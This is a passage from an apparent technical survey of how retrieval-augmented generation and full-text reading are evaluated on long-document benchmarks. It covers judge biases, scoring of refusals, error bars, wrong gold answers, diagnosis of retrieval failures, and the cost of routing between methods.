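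Evidence that judges favor longer answers is mixed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74 percent of decided pairs, though the longer summary may often have been better. In a more controlled test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), each of 50 answers competed with a longer version that added no facts, and three judges still tended to prefer the longer version. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. All three tests compared answers side by side. Length probably matters less when a judge checks a short answer against a gold one, and more when it awards points on a scale, as Loong's judge does.

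A judge may also favor models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Each judge supported its own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 points more than the other judges did. Answer order had an even larger effect, as swapping it reversed the verdict in 55 percent of cases. *Play Favorites* (2025) found favoritism in Claude and GPT judges but none in Llama and Mistral judges, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in the three families it tested.

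On LaRA's 32,000-token set, GPT-4o, which also acts as the judge, scores 78.4 percent with the full text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 77.2 percent. A slight bias toward its own answers could produce that lead. LaRA's comparison of RAG with full-text reading is less vulnerable to this bias, because the same judge marks the same model's answers with both methods.

### Marking refusals

A system that always refuses to answer would score 25 percent on LaRA, because it would get every unanswerable question right. A report on refusals therefore needs at least two figures: the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused and the share of answerable ones.

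*DeclineCraft* (2026) combines the two in one score. Let A be the share of answerable questions that the system attempts and C the share of unanswerable ones that it correctly declines. If both kinds are equally common, the share of its attempts that fall on answerable questions is

P = A ÷ (A + 1 − C),

and the score is the harmonic mean of P and A. A system that always refuses scores 0. One that never refuses has A = 1 and P = 0.5 and scores 0.67, so only a score above 0.67 beats never refusing. The score ignores whether the attempted answers are right, which needs a separate figure.

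On answerable questions, plain accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses two measures that separate them: accuracy among the questions a system answered, and the share of all questions it got right minus the share it got wrong. Both measures distinguish the two models that tied on accuracy in the original FinanceBench test with a shared index.

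| Model | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 59% | +6 |
| Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 21% | −51 |

More recent tests often drop this distinction. The judge in *Bad Genius*, for example, marks refusals on FinanceBench as wrong.

Some replies are hard to classify. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, has a separate category for replies that decline and then answer anyway. In *DeclineCraft*, models without retrieval declined 49.5 percent of the unanswerable questions when every refusal counted, but 17.1 percent when only refusals that identified the gap in the available knowledge counted. F1 can also mishandle refusals. *Eywa* (2026) describes a scoring program that can give credit for refusing an answerable question, and proposes scoring such refusals as zero.

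### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its builders could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the 95 percent interval is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For a system that answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is ±6.4 points on FinanceBench's 150 public questions and ±11 points on the 50 questions of any one type. GPT-5-mini scored 92 percent as an agent and 94 percent when given the right pages, so the two scores are too close to tell apart.

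For a score near 50 percent on the 198 comparison questions in LaRA's 128,000-token set, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±7 points. GPT-4o scored 64.7 percent on these questions with the full text and 40.8 percent with RAG, a gap far too large to be chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 percent with the full text, but its 0.6-point lead over GPT-4o is small enough to be chance. If the questions are split evenly among novels, papers and financial statements, each type has 66, and the interval grows to about ±12 points.

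The formula assumes that questions are independent, but questions about the same document often succeed or fail together, for example if a program garbles one company's tables. FinanceBench's public questions cover only 32 companies, according to *Bad Genius*. On three common benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for such groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. Even a factor of 1.3 would widen FinanceBench's margin of error from ±6.4 points to ±8.3.

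Having a model answer each question several times also reduces the error, since its answers can vary. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance, but repeats can remove at most two thirds of it because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

When two systems answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out, and only those that one system alone gets right matter. Let b be the number that only system A gets right and c the number that only system B gets right. The difference between their scores is (b − c) ÷ n, with a standard error of

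√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

Suppose A answers 126 of 150 questions correctly and B answers 117, so A leads by 6 percentage points. If only A is right on 12 questions (b) and only B is right on 3 (c), the interval is 6 ± 5 points, and A is probably better. If b is 25 and c is 16, the scores are the same but the interval is 6 ± 8, and the lead could be due to chance. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give ±9 in both cases. Readers can calculate the first two intervals only if researchers publish the result for each question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models, which a suite like LaRA, with eleven, would need.

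### Wrong gold answers

Adding questions reduces chance error but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. For *FinanceReasoning*, annotators rechecked 795 test questions from CodeFinQA, a set derived from FinQA, and corrected 55 gold answers, or 6.9 percent. A system that answered every question correctly would score only about 93 percent against the original key. The annotators also reworded 58 questions that were ambiguous or impossible to solve. In a similar set from TAT-QA, 19 of 288 gold answers were wrong.

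After the corrections, DeepSeek-V3's score on CodeFinQA rose from 61.8 to 85.4 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 60.9 to 87.4, which put R1 ahead. The 113 changed questions are only 14 percent of the set, so they can't fully explain gains of 24 and 27 points. The allowed error also shrank from 1 to 0.2 percent, which should have lowered scores. Much of the gain probably came from the new rules, which specify units, percentage formats and decimal places.

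Faulty gold answers make up a larger share of the recorded errors as systems improve. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) attributes 7 of 100 errors on FinQA to the gold answer or the question. If FinanceBench had CodeFinQA's error rate, about ten of its 150 gold answers would be wrong. GPT-5-mini missed only nine questions when it had the right pages, so FinanceBench probably has a somewhat lower rate, but faulty gold answers could still account for several of the nine.

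An easy way to find such faults is to run a few models first and read every answer that the judge marks wrong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* used this method before testing twenty models. It catches correct answers that the key rejects, but not wrong answers that happen to match the key. The corrections need checking too, since human annotators in that study were right only 82.8 percent of the time.

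## Telling retrieval failures from reading failures

Suppose a RAG system wrongly answers "Orrin" when asked whether Calder Pumps or Orrin Valves spent more on research in 2024. The search may have missed Calder's paragraph, or returned Orrin's table without the heading that gives its units. Or both passages may have arrived complete, and the model compared 23 with 15,600 without converting the units. The first two failures call for work on the index, while the third calls for a better model or prompt.

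A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked, because a model guessing between two companies will be right about half the time. In *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), where models assign financial cases to classes, 318 of 437 answers were correct, but in 254 of those the search had not supplied sufficient evidence. Of the wrong answers, 95 came from failed retrieval, 15 from poor reasoning over sufficient evidence, and nine from technical faults.

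### Locating the fault

Finding the faulty part takes four steps.

1. Check whether the retrieved chunks include the right document, the right page and the right passage.
2. Run the same questions again, giving the model only the gold evidence. Papers call this an oracle test.
3. Compare the two scores.
4. Compare the passages that the model cites with the gold evidence.

If a model answers incorrectly from the retrieved chunks but correctly from the gold evidence, retrieval is the likely cause. If it fails in both cases, either the model misreads the evidence or the gold answer is wrong.

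An early comparison of answers from retrieved text with answers from gold evidence shows how much the diagnosis depends on the model. *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) tests models on 2,556 questions about 609 news articles, and most of the questions need two to four facts from different articles. GPT-4 answered 56 percent correctly from six retrieved chunks and 89 percent from the gold evidence, so its main problem was retrieval. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 32 and 36 percent. Better retrieval would hardly have helped it, because it misread negations and confused the order of events. The gain from gold evidence is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the scores with retrieved chunks also include 301 unanswerable questions, which both models handled fairly well.

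The first step depends on how strictly a program matches text. In *Tessera* (2026), a study of retrieval from web pages, exact matching selected 715 questions for an oracle test, but looser matching showed that the evidence for 93 of them had already reached the model. Because gold evidence is short, and a short input might help a model whatever it contains, *Tessera* repeated the test with an arbitrary chunk of similar length from the same page. Accuracy stayed at its original level with the arbitrary chunk and was 16.7 to 50.3 points higher with the evidence chunk, depending on the dataset.

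What the model already knows matters too. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs every question with no evidence, the full text, retrieved evidence and gold evidence, and then calculates how much of the possible gain a method achieves:

R = (S − S₀) ÷ (S_gold − S₀),

where S is the method's score, S₀ the score with no evidence and S_gold the score with gold evidence. GPT-4-Turbo's original FinanceBench scores (9 percent without documents, 19 with a shared index and 85 with the right pages) give R = 10 ÷ 76, or 13 percent, for the shared index. An index of the right filing gives 54 percent, and the full filing gives 92 percent. Xia warns that gold evidence is a reference point and not a ceiling, since annotators may leave out a neighboring sentence that helps. R can therefore exceed 1, and it means nothing if gold evidence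 doesn't improve the score.

Another approach keeps the retrieved chunks the same and changes the model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer gave twenty models the same five chunks for each of 2,967 questions on annual reports. The models averaged 12.0 percent on the 575 questions for which the chunks were insufficient and 77.9 percent on the rest. Spörer attributes 48.9 percent of all failures to retrieval and 44.7 percent to comprehension.

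That split is an average over models of very different strength. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4 percent correctly when the chunks were sufficient. It made about 280 reading errors and some 500 errors from missing evidence, so the search caused about 65 percent of its failures. GPT-4o answered 69.2 percent correctly when the chunks were sufficient. If it did about as well as the average model when they were not, the same search caused only about 40 percent of its failures. As models get better at reading, the same search causes a larger share of their failures. Missing evidence also limits scores on SagaScale, which is why they fall in a narrow range with three chunks.

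### Any needed passage and all needed passages

When a question needs several passages, recall can mean two things. Recall for any passage is the share of questions for which the search found at least one of them, and recall for all passages is the share for which it found every one. If a question needs m passages and the search finds each with probability p, independently of the others, then

any = 1 − (1 − p)^m and all = p^m.

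If each question needs three passages and the search finds each passage independently with probability 0.8, it finds at least one for 1 − 0.2³ = 99 percent of questions and all three for 0.8³ = 51 percent. The average share of passages found is 80 percent, so 99, 80 and 51 percent are all accurate scores for the same system.

This explains much of why RAG does poorly on comparison questions, where it trailed full-text reading by at least 14 points in LaRA. Half of the evidence for a comparison is usually useless. Calder's research spending alone, for example, doesn't show which company spent more. Finding all the evidence also gets much harder as the number of passages grows. In *Fin-RATE*, a question comparing companies needs 5.6 chunks on average. If a search had an independent 80 percent chance of finding each passage, it would find all of six passages for 26 percent of questions. It would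 find all of eleven, one for each document in a typical Loong case, for 9 percent.

Questions that need few passages can still be hard. In *Fin-RATE*, questions that track one company over several years need only 3.0 chunks on average, yet accuracy was 18.60 percent lower on these than on questions about a single document, and 14.35 percent lower on company comparisons. Models mixed up years and misdescribed trends.

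*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a retrieval failure only if no retrieved chunk comes from the gold passage. This works for questions that need one passage. But if a question compares two things and the search finds evidence for only one, a wrong answer would count as the model's failure. The study also found that passing more chunks to the model kept raising the chance of including the evidence, while answer quality peaked at a moderate number of chunks.

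### Where FinanceBench answers are lost

In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (February 2026), Kobeissi and Langlais put the filings behind FinanceBench's 150 public questions into one index, in chunks of 1,024 tokens. They retrieved five chunks per question. Document recall is the share of questions for which at least one chunk came from the right filing. Page recall is the average share of gold pages from which the search returned a chunk. They also used ROUGE-L, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how closely the best-matching chunk followed the wording of the gold evidence.

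A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, then wrote the answers. On the 50 metrics-generated questions, a program accepted an answer if one of its numbers was within about 3 percent of a number in the gold answer.

| Set-up | Document recall | Page recall | Best chunk's match | Correct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.35 | not given |
| Best untrained search | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 12% |
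| Search with a trained page ranker | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 30% |
| Search within the right filing | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 26% |
| Search within the right pages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 34% |

Plain embedding search found the right filing for 88 percent of questions but only 34 percent of the gold pages. Restricting it to the right filing raised page recall to 60 percent. The gain is large because document recall needs only one of the five chunks to come from the right filing, and the other four can come from a different year or company. Even within the right filing, the search missed the other 40 percent of gold pages. One question asks for Amcor's "net AR", which is on page 49 in a line labeled "Trade receivables, net".

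On the 50 numeric questions, the model gave 6 correct answers with the best untrained search, 13 when given the right filing and 17 when given the right pages. The other 33 answers were wrong even with the right pages, so most of the errors in this test arose after retrieval. GPT-4-Turbo's 85 percent from the right pages suggests that a stronger model would make fewer of these errors. Kobeissi and Langlais list their reliance on one model among the study's limits.

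To reduce missed pages, they trained an embedding model on FinanceBench questions, ranked whole pages with it, and searched for chunks only on the top 20. They used separate filings for training and testing. On the numeric questions, page recall reached 0.81, compared with 0.68 for ordinary search confined to the right filing. The score a search method gets when given the right filing is therefore a limit only for that method, and a better method can exceed it. On the 14 questions about earnings documents, however, the trained ranker's page recall was only 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the best untrained search.

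### Answers that must cite their lines

Banerjee and colleagues built a test around the fourth step, checking the citations. In this task, which they call evidence-based generation, every line of the input is numbered, and the model must return its answer with the numbers of the lines that support it. In one example, the question is which smart wearable a Mumbai company launched. The launch of FitBand by Himalaya Inc. is on line 56, and the company's home, Mumbai, is on line 67. To get credit on the joint measure, which requires a correct answer and correct evidence, a model must answer "FitBand" and cite both lines. If it cites only line 56, it gets credit only for the answer.

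They first applied this to MultiHop-RAG, using the 2,255 questions that have an answer. With ten chunks of 256 tokens, the search found at least one gold fact for 82 percent of the questions and every gold fact for only 19 percent. The formulas above fit these figures well. With a 50 percent chance of finding each fact, they predict 83 and 17 percent for the benchmark's mix of questions with two, three and four facts.

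They then tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, on 50 of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to cite lines.

| Input | Questions with all facts in the input | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14 | 58 | 42 | 38 |
| 10 chunks | 28 | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| 50 chunks | 58 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
| 200 chunks | 90 | 76 | 74 | 66 |
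| Full articles | 100 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

Full text scored 26 to 34 points higher than RAG with ten chunks, but the two methods had different tasks. For full-text reading, the researchers supplied the articles that held the evidence and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all, while the RAG system had to search all 609 articles. The gap therefore includes the points RAG lost by having to find the right articles. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a test on equal collections to later work. They also used a single embedding search, without reranking or splitting up the question. Full text led RAG with 200 chunks by 8 to 12 points, which is about four to six of the 50 questions and could partly be chance.

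A repeat of the test used 200 questions and three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. The models scored 13 to 36 points higher with the full text than with ten chunks, so the small sample does not explain the full text's advantage.

GPT-5 answered 58 percent of the questions correctly from four chunks, although those chunks held all the necessary facts for only 14 percent of the questions. Of the 50 questions, 37 are comparisons or questions about the order of events. Their answers are mostly "yes", "no", "before" or "after", so a model can guess many of them.

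The joint scores for RAG need similar care. GPT-5 scored 34 percent on the joint measure with four chunks, which would be impossible if it had to cite every gold fact. The scoring evidently did not require citations for facts that the search missed, since those facts have no line numbers in the input. The measure also does not penalize citing extra lines. It is therefore more useful for full-text reading, where all the evidence is present, than for comparing full-text reading with RAG.

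### A paper hidden among ten others

For QASPER-MP, Banerjee and colleagues hid each QASPER paper among ten others from the same collection. Questions such as "What evaluation metrics were used?" could apply to any of the eleven, so they added a short cue to each question, either an author's surname or two or three words from the title. RAG and full-text reading used the same eleven papers. RAG gave the model three paragraphs, in one version with only a title line and in another placed back among the paper's title, abstract and section headings. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, marked the answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows average scores on the 38 questions that have an answer.

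| Model | Full text | 3 paragraphs | 3 paragraphs with paper structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Averaged over all 50 questions, the two methods score much closer together, and GPT-5 does better with RAG (0.55 against 0.48). This is because RAG systems refused more often. With three bare paragraphs, models refused 24 to 40 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18 percent with the full text. As in LaRA, refusing after a failed search is correct when a question is unanswerable, so retrieval failures raised the RAG scores on the 12 unanswerable questions.

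The search also had trouble identifying the paper. In a harder version, it had to find the evidence among all 281 or so papers. As with LaRA's numbered papers, a chunk often doesn't show which paper it came from, so a cue from the title matches nothing in it. Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the index with the title at the start of each paragraph. On 200 questions, the share with all the evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5 to 61.0 percent. GPT-5's score on the answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and the other four models also improved. All five still did better when given the eleven papers in full, with GPT-5 scoring 0.76.

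Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss of surrounding context. But some of the gap must come from search, because the improved index missed part of the evidence for 39 percent of the questions. The index also lacked authors' names, which are the only cue to the right paper in about half of the questions. The layout for full-text reading had fields for the title, abstract and sections, but not for authors. When the names were the only cue, a model had to know who wrote the paper, find the name in the text, or work out which paper fitted the question.

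### Failures with the evidence in the input

When the three leading models read the full MultiHop-RAG articles, they still got 14 to 22 percent of the answers wrong, and retrieval did not cause these errors. The models did much worse at citing evidence. Sonnet 4.5 answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, but gave a correct answer with complete evidence on only 8 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both did so on 28 percent. Often a model gave the right answer but cited only one of the facts it needed.

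Requiring citations can cause errors. GPT-OSS-120B answered 75 percent of the questions correctly from the full text when it only had to answer, and 54 percent when it also had to cite lines. Nemotron fell from 75.5 to 48.2 percent, while Sonnet 4.5 rose from 68 to 82 percent. Testers who add citations to a benchmark should therefore also run it without them.

A further test used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides sentences in long stretches of book text. In one example, a character says he is lactose intolerant, another hidden sentence describes cappuccino as espresso with steamed milk, and the question is who cannot drink a cappuccino. Across questions of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the person 64.6 percent of the time and the sentence about the food or drink 21.4 percent, probably because it had already learned facts such as what is in a cappuccino. When the researchers replaced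 the second sentence with a false one, such as a claim that black coffee is brewed in milk, average accuracy across the models fell from 76.2 to 69.2 percent. Some models evidently relied on what they had learned in training rather than on the text.

The order of the passages also matters. Banerjee and colleagues gave four models the same chunks in two orders, one from the embedding search and one from a reranker. The reranked order gave better answers in 15 of 20 comparisons, though each comparison used only eight questions. Recall is the same for both orders, so it cannot detect failures caused by passage order.

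In Spörer's study of annual reports, 12 of the 20 models correctly gave the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that reports in crores (tens of millions). The other eight received the same chunks, so their failures were probably in reading. The cause of failure is less clear for a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. Only two models matched the gold answer, a list of five areas for growth, including skin care and plant-based foods. The others tended to confuse these with the company's three formal reporting segments, which were also in the retrieved text. Spörer treats this as a reading failure, but many analysts would call the three reporting segments the right answer.

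## Using benchmark results to choose or build a working system

A system's score can fall sharply when the system moves from a benchmark to a company's own documents and questions. FinSAgent, for example, retrieved much less of the evidence on two in-house datasets than on FinanceBench. Researchers have measured several differences between benchmarks and working systems that could cause such drops, including the size of the document collection.

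### Searching 145,897 filings

LOFin, the benchmark from *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*, requires systems to search 145,897 annual, quarterly and current reports from 516 companies. The main test has 1,389 questions: 1,112 from FinQA, the 150 public FinanceBench questions, and 127 new ones that need several documents. GPT-4o added missing companies and years to FinQA's questions. For example, "What are the total operating expenses for 2016?" became a question about Lockheed Martin.

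The table compares ordinary embedding search, which gives the model ten passages, with HiREC, the LOFin team's system. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Gold pages found | Correct, all questions | Correct, FinanceBench questions | Correct, multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 34.8 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| HiREC | 45.4 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 14.2 |
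| Gold pages supplied | 100 | 65.9 | not given | not given |

HiREC picks filings before it looks for passages. A model summarizes each filing's cover page (company, report type, period), and the search matches the question against these summaries to choose five filings. A small model then discards irrelevant passages, checks whether the rest are enough to answer the question, and writes a new query if something is missing. When asked how Adobe's operating income changed from 2015 to 2016, the system found the 2015 figure, detected that the 2016 figure was missing, and searched for it. The published example gives 46 percent as the correct answer, but the two figures it quotes, $903.1 million and $1,493.6 million, show an increase of 65.4 percent.

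Microsoft's agent answered 92 percent of the FinanceBench questions when it searched only 84 filings. The larger collection doesn't explain the whole gap to 50 percent, because GPT-4o is an older model and often failed on LOFin even when given the right pages. Identifying the filing first, by company and period, helps a great deal when thousands of filings share the same template.

### Questions about every document

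CorpusQA, the January 2026 benchmark, has questions that can't be answered from a small set of passages. For example, among all universities that admit fewer than half of their applicants, which have a graduation rate more than 15 points above the group's average? Lu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in three ways, and the table shows percentages of correct answers. The memory agent reads the whole collection piece by piece, updates a fixed-size set of notes, and answers from the notes.

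| Size of collection, up to | Full text | Memory agent | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| 1 million tokens | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| 4 million tokens | too long | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 million tokens | too long | 11.1 | 1.2 |

The test's design partly caused RAG's collapse. In most of the runs at 4 and 10 million tokens, the system retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents, so it could not have retrieved all the evidence. Lu and colleagues did not test agents that search, and the memory agent is not a ready substitute. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, it averaged 13 hours per question on the largest collections and got 2 of 12 right.

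Lu and colleagues' method of producing the gold answers is more useful to a company than any of the tested systems. Three models extracted each value from each document several times, and a value counted only if a clear majority of the results agreed. A program put the values into one table and answered the questions with database queries. People checked 1,000 extracted records from each of two document sets and at first disagreed with 6 percent in one set and 1 percent in the other, but in a second review the reviewers sided with the models in every disputed case. A company that often needs counts and rankings could build such a table once and query it. But it would have to know in advance which fields it needs, and unlike Lu and colleagues, it couldn't discard documents on which the models disagree.

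### Short and ambiguous questions

LOFin's questions name the company and the year, but the questions people ask at work are less explicit. *FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and bankers typed into a financial question service. One is "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue". To answer it, a system must work out that MS is Morgan Stanley, that CAGR is the compound annual growth rate, and which years count as recent. About 90 percent of the questions contain three or more abbreviations or technical terms.

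Financial experts rewrote 500 of FinDER's questions in full. With the best embedding model, the precision of the retrieved passages was 33.9 on the rewritten questions and 25.7 on the originals. Keyword search did poorly on both (13.1 and 10.8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers scored 9 out of 100 without documents, 34 with the ten best passages and 66 with the right section of the report. FinDER has only the latest 10-K from each of 490 companies, so the wording of questions alone can make even a small collection hard to search. No benchmark covered here combines questions like FinDER's with a collection as large as LOFin's.

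One way to improve retrieval is to have a model rewrite each question before the search. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, trained models to do this and found that the best style of rewriting depends on the search method. BM25 works best with keywords, one embedding model with questions, and another with long descriptive passages. A company that replaces its search engine should therefore test its rewriting prompt again. The gains on financial documents were small. With the strongest embedding model, the ranking score rose from 9.1 to 10.8 out of 100.

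FinDER also gives a rare measure of how often real questions have no answer in the documents. Choi and colleagues started with 7,000 questions and removed the 19 percent or so for which they found no evidence in the company's latest 10-K, leaving 5,703. Some of the missing answers may be in older filings or other kinds of document, but 19 percent is well above the 10 percent at which RAG overtook full-text reading on LaRA's longer texts.

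### One book and twenty books

Many benchmarks, including QASPER, NovelQA and LaRA, give the system the right document. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, measured how much difficulty this leaves out. They gave agents the novels from ∞Bench as text files, alone or in sets of up to twenty, and asked questions that were each about a single book.

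The agents worked in three conditions. In the first they had only the files and ordinary search commands. In the second they also had a one-level index, which was a table for each book listing a short summary of each chapter and the names that appear in it. In the third the index had two levels, and every chapter's summary stayed in the agent's input. The table shows scores on English open questions, out of 1, for GPT-5.4-mini running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

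| Books | Text files only | One-level index | Two-level index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The index did not help with one book. The agent searched the text for the names in the question and read the passages around them, which is roughly what it would have done with the index. With twenty books, the agent without an index often failed to find the right book. The two-level index also failed, probably because the summaries of every chapter in twenty books filled the agent's input before it had read any of the books.

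The gap between 0.26 and 0.46 is a little over twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a smaller gap in the same direction (0.30 and 0.35). Codex scored below 0.10 on Chinese questions in all three conditions with twenty books. The multiple-choice scores fell less, but the models probably remember many of these novels.

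A test on one document therefore can't show whether a system needs an index. A company that chose its design from the one-book results would skip indexing and then lose nearly half of the achievable score on twenty books. The index also made the agent cheaper to run. With twenty books, the agent used 68.3 million tokens per question without an index and 32.5 million with a one-level index. He and colleagues put the cost at $52 and $25, which are upper bounds because they include the full price of text each time the agent resends it.

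### What a question costs

Model providers charge separate rates for input and output tokens. *Route Before Retrieve*, by Chen and colleagues, lists costs for Qwen3-235B that work out at $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.13 per million output tokens. The table applies these rates to a filing of 116,000 tokens, the average in FinanceBench, and assumes answers of 300 tokens. It leaves out the cost of running the search engine.

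| Design | Input tokens per question | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, 5 chunks | 3,000 | $1.20 |
| RAG, 30 chunks | 18,000 | $5.40 |
| Full text, first reading | 116,000 | $33 |
| Full text, from stored input | 116,000 | $3.60 |
| Agent, Microsoft's token count | 114,800 | $32 |
| Agent, NVIDIA's token count | 764,100 | $220 |

The two agent rows differ because they cover different agents doing different tasks. Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft tested their agent on FinanceBench, where it used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. That total includes output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, so $32 is too low. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) measured an agent at NVIDIA that only returns a ranked list of documents, so writing the answer would cost extra. It took 107 seconds per query, against 0.67 seconds for an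 ordinary search, and raised the ranking score by 8.7 points out of 100.

Using a different model changes the dollar amounts more than the ratios. Figures from He and colleagues imply about $0.76 per million tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, which would make every row roughly two to three times as expensive.

Stored input can change which method costs less. Many providers keep a long input for a limited time and charge less for it when the next request begins with the same text. The table uses a tenth of the normal rate for this repeated text. At that rate, an analyst who asks 17 or more questions about one filing in a single session pays less for full text than for 30 fresh chunks per question, even counting the first reading. Asking one question about each of 17 filings saves nothing, because each request begins with a different text. Agents also benefit, since they resend the growing conversation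 at each step.

### Choosing a method for each question

A system can also use RAG for most questions and read the full text only when needed. Self-Route, introduced in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), first gives the model five chunks and tells it to write "unanswerable" if they are not enough. The system keeps the model's response unless it is "unanswerable", in which case the model receives the full text.

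On nine datasets, RAG and full text gave identical answers to 63 percent of the questions, so reading the full text often used more tokens without changing the answer. Self-Route gives the model the full text only when it declines to answer from the retrieved chunks. With this method, GPT-4o averaged 48.9, compared with 48.7 with full text and 32.6 with RAG, and used 61 percent of the tokens of full text. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.3 points lower with Self-Route than with full text but used only 38 percent of the tokens. Retrieving five chunks used fewer tokens overall than retrieving one, because the model declined less often and so read fewer full texts.

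Self-Route relies on the model to recognize when its retrieved passages are inadequate. If the search returns Calder's 2023 balance sheet for a question about 2024, the model may answer from it without reading the full text. When a question is unanswerable, a correct refusal triggers a full reading, which costs more and gives the model a second chance to make something up.

Pre-Route, the program from *Route Before Retrieve* (May 2026), chooses between RAG and the full text before any search. A model receives the question, the document's title, type, length and opening, and the name of the model that will answer. Following its prompt, it makes a series of judgments, such as whether the evidence is likely to be scattered and whether the text fits the context window, and then chooses. A choice counts as correct if it gives the better answer or, when both answers are equally good, costs less.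 On LaRA's unanswerable questions, Pre-Route chose correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Self-Route.

The table shows average scores from 0 to 4 on LaRA and percentages of correct answers on LongBench v2, where RAG used seven chunks. The share of questions the system sent to full text is in parentheses. Qwen3-235B made Pre-Route's decisions.

| Method | LaRA, Qwen-Max | LaRA, DeepSeek-R1 | LongBench v2, Qwen-Max | LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 |
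|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 3.20 | 3.38 | 44 | 49 |
| Always full text | 3.36 | 3.44 | 48 | 53 |
| Self-Route | 3.28 (37%) | 3.36 (31%) | 46 (50%) | 54 (35%) |
| Pre-Route | 3.31 (23%) | 3.47 (27%) | 47 (39%) | 55 (40%) |

On LaRA, Pre-Route scored higher than Self-Route and read fewer texts in full. On LongBench v2, their scores differ by about five questions out of 503, which could easily be chance, and with DeepSeek-R1, Pre-Route read more texts in full. Chen and colleagues developed the prompt on other questions from LaRA, so LongBench v2 is the fairer test.

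At the prices above, sending 37 percent of questions to full text after a RAG attempt costs about $13 per thousand questions. Pre-Route, at 23 percent, costs about $10. The routing decisions account for $1.07 of that, nearly as much as answering with five chunks. Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to make the decisions, which cuts their cost to $0.16. Both methods cost much less than the $33 for always reading the full text. They save almost nothing if the text is already in storage, and neither helps with a collection too large for the context window.

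### What the suites do not measure

The documents in LaRA, Loong, UDA, FinanceBench, LOFin, FinDER and CorpusQA stay the same throughout a test, whereas a company's documents change. When someone corrects a report, replaces a policy or deletes a draft, the index may keep returning the old version. LOFin covers more than two decades of filings, but most of its questions specify the year. FinDER avoids the problem by keeping only the latest 10-K. CorpusQA's prompt instructs the model to use the latest file when two values conflict, but Lu and colleagues report no separate score for such cases.

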